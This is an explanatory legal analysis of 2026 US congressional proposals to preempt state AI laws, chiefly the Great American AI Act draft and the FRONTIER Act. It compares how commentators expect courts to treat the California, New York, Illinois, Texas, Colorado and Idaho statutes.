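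No one had formally introduced the draft by late March 2026, and Latham & Watkins expected it to change. Blackburn had worked on it with the White House and expected negotiations to continue, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). By June 10, the administration was offering to support the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and federal age verification in return for a law blocking state AI laws, according to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (2026). Free speech groups objected.

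Such a trade could undo much of what Blackburn's clauses preserve, because the protections for state law in Titles IV and V limit only those titles. If Congress passed them alongside a separate, broader preemption provision, that provision could preempt a stricter state chatbot law that Title V leaves in place. Section 1701 would help only if Congress kept it and applied it to the whole package, and even then it would protect only general laws.

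## The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026

The draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026, sorts state laws by stage of an AI model's life, whereas Blackburn's March draft sorted them by subject, such as chatbots or digital replicas. The federal government would govern how companies make a model, and the states would govern what happens once it is available for use. Obernolte, a California Republican, had defended the 2025 moratorium, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had favored more oversight of AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over preemption.

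Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is the preemption provision. For three years after enactment, it would bar states and cities from adopting, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". In exchange, the draft would place federal duties on the companies that train the most advanced models.

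### Weights, development and deployment

The draft defines an AI model as "the set of parameter values or weights" that make up a mathematical function for turning inputs into predictions. A machine learning process must have calculated those values from training data. In a chatbot, the model is the list of numbers that training produced. The definition does not cover the app on the user's phone, the company's standing instructions to the model or the filters that check its answers.

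The bid spreadsheet, the benefits rules engine and Earnest's early scorecard contain no model in this sense, because people supplied the weights and rules. A scorecard fitted by logistic regression probably contains one, since textbooks usually treat logistic regression as a machine learning method. The résumé ranker and the language model behind a chatbot clearly qualify.

The definition sets no minimum size, and Section 121 protects the development of any model. A bank that fits a scorecard to ten thousand loans is therefore a model developer for the purposes of preemption. The draft's federal duties would not apply to the bank, because they cover only "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and only if the developer's revenue exceeds $50 million.

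Section 123, which covers templates for documenting models, defines an AI model as a software component that uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques". This is nearly the House moratorium's definition, but it applies only within section 123. If section 121 used it, a hand-written program could count as a model, and perhaps a chatbot's filters could too. It would then be very hard to distinguish a model from the product around it.

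The draft defines "development" as what a developer does or directs with respect to a model "prior to its deployment". Its examples are setting training objectives, training, fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model meets safety thresholds for release. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a narrower purpose. A person who fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes the developer of the new version.

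Under Section 121, to "deploy" a model is to make it available "for use, copying, or combination with other software". The draft's frontier duties use a narrower definition, which requires the developer to give the model to a third party and excludes access for development or assessment. Because Section 121 has neither limit, a company that lends an unreleased model to an outside tester may already have deployed it under that section. An employer that trains a résumé ranker and gives it to its own recruiters has probably done so too. The broader definition favors the states because their authority begins at deployment.

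The draft is less clear about updates to a model that a company has already released. If a state orders a company to retrain a chatbot that is on sale, the order comes after the old model's deployment, but the retraining comes before the new model's deployment. The draft does not settle which deployment counts.

### What the states would keep

Section 121 exempts any state law "of general applicability" but does not define the phrase. It omits the two conditions that had weakened earlier exceptions. A state would not have to find a non-AI system with "comparable functions", as under the House moratorium, or show that its law puts no "disproportionate burden" on AI, as under the Blackburn-Cruz compromise.

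The same paragraph preserves common-law remedies. A jury could still find that a company trained its model carelessly and award damages to someone the model harmed, even though the state's legislature could not regulate how models are trained. This exception changes the usual result under *Riegel*, in which the Supreme Court treated a jury verdict and a statute as the same kind of requirement. A company might argue that the word "remedy" saves only the right to damages and not the state's standard of care. But that reading would leave plaintiffs with no state standard on which to base a claim for damages, and *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists product liability claims among those the draft preserves.

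Another exception covers any law "applicable to activities occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model, including laws on the distribution, offering or use of any system, product or service built on a model. Read literally, the exception could be too broad, because a statute that regulated both training and use would be "applicable to" use. A state could then protect a training rule by putting it in the same act as a chatbot rule. A court would almost certainly avoid that result by judging each provision separately, but the draft refers to "any State law or regulation", as the House moratorium did, and gives no instruction on whether to separate provisions.

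The section's findings describe its purpose as preempting state regulation "specifically targeting" model development, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* also uses "targeting." A state could cite this wording to argue that the operative verb covers only laws aimed at development, not laws that affect it indirectly.

The House moratorium barred only enforcement, whereas section 121 also bars states from establishing laws or continuing them in effect. When section 121 expired after three years, a state could presumably enforce its older laws again. A law that the state passed during the three years would be easier to challenge, because a company could argue that the state had no power to establish it and would have to enact it again.

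### Three state laws that the draft would replace

The draft would most directly displace legislation from California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 requires companies that train the most advanced models to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish information about each new model, and report serious safety incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly identical transparency rules. Illinois's SB 315, which was still awaiting signature when the draft came out, adds audits by outside firms.

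The draft would turn these duties into federal ones. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire a federally licensed auditor. It would have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. Violations could carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also changes the definition of a reportable incident and the structure of the penalties. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and could sue under the federal rules, a power that Section 121 expressly protects.

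Bullock thinks the federal version would be much stronger on this subject. xAI complied with California's law by publishing a cursory framework, and he sees no realistic way for California to demand more. In Illinois, the companies would choose and pay their auditors, and the state gave no agency the power to write detailed rules. He expects auditors to compete to cause the least trouble. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for frameworks, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license auditors and write rules on their conflicts of interest.

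He concludes that the draft as written would do more harm than good, mainly because section 121 reaches well beyond these three laws.

### Bullock's functional test

Bullock expects courts to look past a state law's wording to its effect, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* with California's ban on selling certain pork. He says courts have applied similar tests under federal statutes on energy efficiency, clean air and trucking, but concedes that those statutes use broader wording than "specifically regulating".

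In his view, section 121 would probably preempt a state law if the law functions mainly to regulate development, whatever it purports to regulate, or if a company could realistically comply only by changing how it develops its models. He accepts that the draft's narrower phrase and its exception for later activities would protect some laws that merely affect development.

Bullock lists four state measures that the draft would "almost certainly" preempt:

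- Texas's TRAIGA, which among other things prohibits developing an AI system that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct, or one intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes.
- California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.
- Colorado's SB 26-189, on automated decisions.
- Some of California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making.

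He is less certain about state laws on chatbots and children, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. These laws put duties on the company that offers the chatbot, but he thinks the company might have to train or fine-tune a model to meet them.

### The missing word "model"

The newsletter Out of Control calls the same provision extremely narrow. It mainly objects that Bullock keeps shortening "AI model development" to "AI development". It estimates that companies produce dozens of significant frontier models a year, while people build hundreds of thousands of AI systems, and probably millions. Most of those builders use an existing model and never change its weights. A state law about what they build would concern activities after deployment, even if it calls them "developers".

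The criticism is partly fair. Bullock quotes the definition of development in full, so he has not overlooked the word, but three of his four examples regulate "systems" or "technology", and he does not explain how they reach models. The newsletter makes the opposite mistake by suggesting that only a few companies develop models. Only a few develop frontier models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but section 121 is not limited to frontier models. A vendor that trains its own résumé ranker is a model developer, and so is a small company that fine-tunes a model it downloaded for free.

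The word therefore matters a great deal for laws on chatbots, which mostly run on models that someone else trained. It matters less for laws on scoring software, because the company selling the software may well have trained the model itself.

### The disputed laws, one at a time

Texas's ban on child impersonation shows why the difference between a system and a model matters. A person can build a chatbot that poses as a child by writing a page of instructions for an existing model, which involves no training, so section 121 would not protect it from the ban. Fine-tuning an image model on abuse material changes the weights, which counts as development under the draft, so Texas's ban on developing such a system would apply to an act that the draft reserves to the federal government.

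The newsletter answers that Texas's law bars the attorney general from seeking civil penalties "for an artificial intelligence system that has not been deployed". This limit is strong evidence that the law mostly concerns what happens after release. The newsletter also claims that Texas can never enforce the law against model development, but the limit does not show this. Once a system has been released, the state could still sue over how and why someone developed it. A company could object that such a suit punishes conduct before deployment. Texas could avoid the objection by suing over the release, and its general criminal laws on abuse material would remain available in any case. Trahan's office lists laws on such material among the general laws that the draft preserves.

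Bullock's "almost certainly" is hard to defend for Colorado's law. The exception for use covers the law's duties to notify people, explain adverse decisions and offer human review, because they all concern the use of software. The law also puts duties on those who develop decision tools, or components meant for them. The newsletter's view is that some component makers might be model developers but most are not. If vendors commonly train their own ranking models, the share could be larger than that. Even then, Colorado could enforce any duty that arises when the vendor sells the tool, because the draft preserves laws on "distribution" and "offering".

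Both sides agree that AB 2013 is at risk, though the newsletter mentions only the parts about data used to train models. California's one remaining argument is that publishing a summary does not change how anyone trains a model, and that a company could write the summary on the day of release. But the same argument would save SB 53, which also makes companies describe what they did before release. A judge would be reluctant to accept a reading that saved the laws the sponsors meant to replace.

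The two commentators also agree about section 7153 of California's privacy regulations, which applies to businesses that use personal information to train automated decision-making technology. The newsletter accepts that this section probably regulates model development. The rules on how businesses use the finished technology would survive preemption.

Idaho's law is the easiest case. It covers anyone who offers a conversational AI service to the public, and requires disclosures, a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, safety measures for minors, and privacy tools. The newsletter lists ways to comply without retraining a model, including account settings, filters on the model's answers, parental controls, and human review. The law also provides that it "shall not create liability for the developer of an AI model" when another company's chatbot breaks the rules. DLA Piper's *Unpacking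 the Great American AI Act* likewise predicts that laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots will be unaffected.

| State law | Bullock | Out of Control | What the draft's wording favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Preempted | Preempted | Preempted |
| California AB 2013 | Almost certainly preempted | Parts arguably preempted | Probably preempted |
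| Texas TRAIGA's bans on developing harmful systems | Almost certainly preempted | Enforceable | Mostly enforceable; doubtful against someone who trains or fine-tunes a model |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Almost certainly preempted | Enforceable, except perhaps against some component makers | Enforceable on the use of tools; some doubt about vendors that train their own models |
| Idaho Conversational AI Safety Act | Possibly preempted | Enforceable | Very probably enforceable |

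### Duties that a company can meet only by retraining

According to the newsletter, a law on AI systems probably would not "specifically" regulate model development merely because compliance required changes to the model, though it might, and very few state laws require such changes. That is true of the laws Bullock names, but a few kinds of rule come closer to requiring them.

A state might ban certain outputs from models that anyone can download. Users can remove a filter outside the model, so a company can comply only by changing the weights or not releasing them. The law regulates distribution, which the draft leaves to the states, but it works by controlling training. Under *Harris*, a judge would ask whether the ban "functions as a command" to train the model differently.

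The answer would depend partly on how the state words its rule. A rule against releasing a model without first testing it for dangerous knowledge plainly dictates what happens before release. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the draft would forbid such testing requirements. A rule against releasing a model that explains how to make nerve gas lets the company choose how to comply, with more options than slaughterhouses had under California's pork ban. The company could filter its training data, train the model to refuse, keep the weights private and filter the answers, or cancel the release.

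Rules about what a model has learned are harder to defend against preemption. Suppose a state gave singers the right to have their recordings removed from a voice model. Section 121 would very probably preempt that rule because it would regulate the weights themselves, and removing a recording's influence from finished weights would generally require further training. Tennessee's ELVIS Act requires only that the finished product not imitate the singer. A company could comply by blocking requests that name an artist, though a determined user might get around the block.

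The same reasoning applies to discrimination by a scoring model. The cleanest remedy is often to retrain the model without the variable that causes the problem. But an employer can also change the cutoff, stop using the score or buy another product, so a law against discriminatory results does not require retraining. Whether a rule can "realistically" be met without retraining is a factual question about the technology, and the answer could change as filters and training methods improve. A state law might then become preempted, or stop being preempted, even though neither statute had changed.

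### The objection that safety work comes before release

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which published Haykel's ratings of state laws, rejects the division by stage itself. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* argues that all core safety work happens during development. A company that puts someone else's model into an app cannot see the training data or change the weights, so a state that may regulate only that company is left with a business that has little power to fix safety problems.

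The claim is too strong about how products work. The newsletter's list of filters, instructions and account settings shows that a chatbot operator can do a good deal without changing the model. Neither these tools nor training could guarantee compliance if a state required a chatbot to be *incapable* of encouraging self-harm. The group's argument is more convincing for problems whose cause is hidden in the training data.

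Its argument about evidence is better. Most AI systems do not discriminate by design, so a rejected applicant usually cannot prove intent. The developer holds the records that might show why a model treats groups differently. Under the draft, an applicant could still sue under a general civil rights law and demand the developer's existing documents through the court. But the state probably could not require developers to create such records, because a rule about documenting model training specifically regulates development. The right to sue might be of little use if the developer kept no records.

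The group's argument also carries a legal risk. It describes state rules on addictive algorithms, harmful chatbots and abuse material as "development-level requirements by definition", because companies can comply only by training their models differently. Under Bullock's test, a company would need to prove exactly that to have those laws preempted, so the draft would remove more state laws if judges found the group's technical claim convincing.

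Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the draft, reads it the opposite way. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), she described it as setting a national standard for how companies develop models while "preserving the ability of states and parents to protect children". The June draft contains no sentence to that effect. One in section 121 would have protected child safety laws from both Bullock's test and the group's argument.

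### The list from Trahan's office and one-to-one preemption

Bullock proposes a narrower bargain, which he calls one-to-one preemption. States would lose only their laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and in return Congress would enact strong federal rules on those subjects. He notes that some commentators believe section 121 already works this way. He writes that if the sponsors agreed, a clarifying amendment would win over most AI safety advocates and others who oppose the draft, including child safety groups.

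The answers that Trahan's office published with the draft show that the office intended a wider reach. It lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws that the draft would "federalize", and AB 2013 and part of California's SB 942 as laws that it would "preempt". Section 121 would stop states from enforcing any of these laws, and the two groups differ in what would replace them.

The draft's replacement for AB 2013 would cover far fewer companies. The office objects that California's rule applies to developers of every size, including startups and open-source projects, and explains that the draft would require transparency only from frontier developers. Neither California nor federal law would require smaller developers to summarize their training data. This policy is defensible, but it reduces regulation as well as moving it to the federal level.

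The office describes SB 942, California's transparency law for large generative AI services, as requiring companies to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. The draft would instead have a federal standards agency develop voluntary standards. Including this law even in part is odd, because software outside the model can label a picture after the model produces it. Such a watermarking duty would survive on the newsletter's reading. If the office thinks otherwise, at least one sponsor's view of section 121 is closer to Bullock's than to the draft defender's.

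The office does not identify which part of SB 942 it means. A court would give little weight to an explanation from one member's staff, though a company could still quote it.

Bullock worries even more about future state laws. He sees the three frontier laws as a foundation for stricter rules, and expects states to pass some in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as the risks become harder to deny. Section 121 would block those laws when he thinks they would matter most, and he fears that Congress might leave the 2026 framework unchanged. The three-year limit partly addresses this concern, since states would regain their power unless Congress renewed the section. Trahan's office presents the limit as a way to make Congress return to the subject.

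### The FRONTIER Act narrows the provision

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a separate bill containing the part of their draft that deals with the most advanced models. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as developed within the framework of the Great American AI Act. The four members who had backed the June draft joined as sponsors.

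Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) replaces the division between development and deployment with a "Covered Subject Area", which includes a developer's disclosures about how it manages catastrophic risk and outside audits of that work. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds incident reporting and explains that states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare the first two.

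This is very close to the bargain Bullock proposed the same month. AB 2013 would probably survive, because a disclosure about training data falls within the covered area only if it relates to catastrophic risk. The exemptions listed in the summary also include generally applicable laws, rules on the deployment and use of AI, laws protecting minors, and state procurement rules. Two of these exceptions would favor Idaho's law, and the argument about retraining a chatbot would no longer matter.

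The bill achieves this without a careful definition of a model. It gives "artificial intelligence model" the meaning in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which, as passed, defined artificial intelligence but not an AI model. It drops the June draft's definition, which mentioned weights and training data. This gap would have been serious in the House moratorium, but it does little harm here because the bill defines catastrophic risk by reference to a frontier developer's frontier model. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A state rule on a bank's scorecard cannot fall within that definition, whether or not a scorecard is a model.

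The new provision is broader than the June draft in one respect. It covers disclosures and audits that relate to a model's release or deployment, if they concern catastrophic risk. A state could not avoid preemption by requiring an audit of a frontier model's catastrophic risks after its release, as it might have tried to do under the June draft.

The bill's federal requirements also do not fully replace the state authority it would preempt. The bill requires a yearly compliance audit only of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months, and ongoing assessment by a licensed auditor only of those that have spent at least $10 billion. Separate revenue thresholds also apply. A developer below the $1 billion threshold that trained a frontier model would have to publish a report on it but would not need a federal audit, and states apparently could not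 require one.

### The three test laws under the June draft

Massachusetts, Illinois and Maryland would keep almost everything that the test laws require.

| State law or duty | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 93A, used against unfair lending software | Enforceable | A general law |
| Settlement terms on testing and documenting models | Probably enforceable | The statute is general, and the yearly tests concern models in use |
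| Illinois's general ban on job discrimination, used against a résumé ranker | Enforceable | A general law |
| Illinois's AI notice duty | Enforceable | It concerns an employer's use of AI |
| Illinois's ban on AI use that results in discrimination | Very probably enforceable | An employer can comply without retraining a model |
| Maryland's conditions on buying commercial AI | Very probably enforceable | They apply to products that companies have already made available |
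| Maryland's rules for AI that agencies build themselves | Open to argument | Rules on training or testing before first use concern development |

Massachusetts would not need the exceptions in the Earnest case, because neither the early scorecard nor the knockout rule contains a model as the draft defines it. If the scorecard were fitted, the settlement term most open to challenge would be the inventory of training data and parameters, because it records how the lender built the model. Massachusetts could answer that the draft's test is whether the *law* is general, and that Chapter 93A is a general law. That answer would be weaker if a future settlement required a lender to test each new model before its first use, because such testing counts as development under the draft.

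The AI subsection of the Illinois Human Rights Act fares far better under the draft than it did under the 2025 proposals. The exception for general laws does not cover the subsection because it singles out AI, but the draft allows states to single out AI as long as they regulate its use. An employer that trained its own ranker could argue that the ban on discriminatory results controls its training, but it would have to explain why it could not simply stop using the ranker.

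The June draft nearly reverses the House moratorium's effect on Maryland. The moratorium threatened the state's conditions on commercial products more than its rules for AI that agencies build themselves. Section 121 leaves the conditions on commercial products alone, but it has no exception for a state's own projects, and an agency that fine-tunes a model fits the definition of a developer. If Maryland's policies set rules for how the agency trains or evaluates that model before using it, they would literally regulate development. Congress probably would not want to stop a state from supervising its own programmers, and a court could use the presumption against preemption to avoid that result.

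Under the FRONTIER Act, none of the three laws would be at serious risk, because none concerns catastrophic risk.

### Status in December 2026

The June draft was a request for comments, and Congress has not enacted any part of it. Soon after its release, ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought it unlikely to pass committee or the House, because parts of the industry and several members opposed it. According to Bullock, the House Democrats' commission on AI complained that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

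According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced, and had taken no further action as of early September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17.

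Voters elected a new Congress on November 3, 2026, and it takes office on January 3, 2027. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act, with either version of its preemption provision or a new one.
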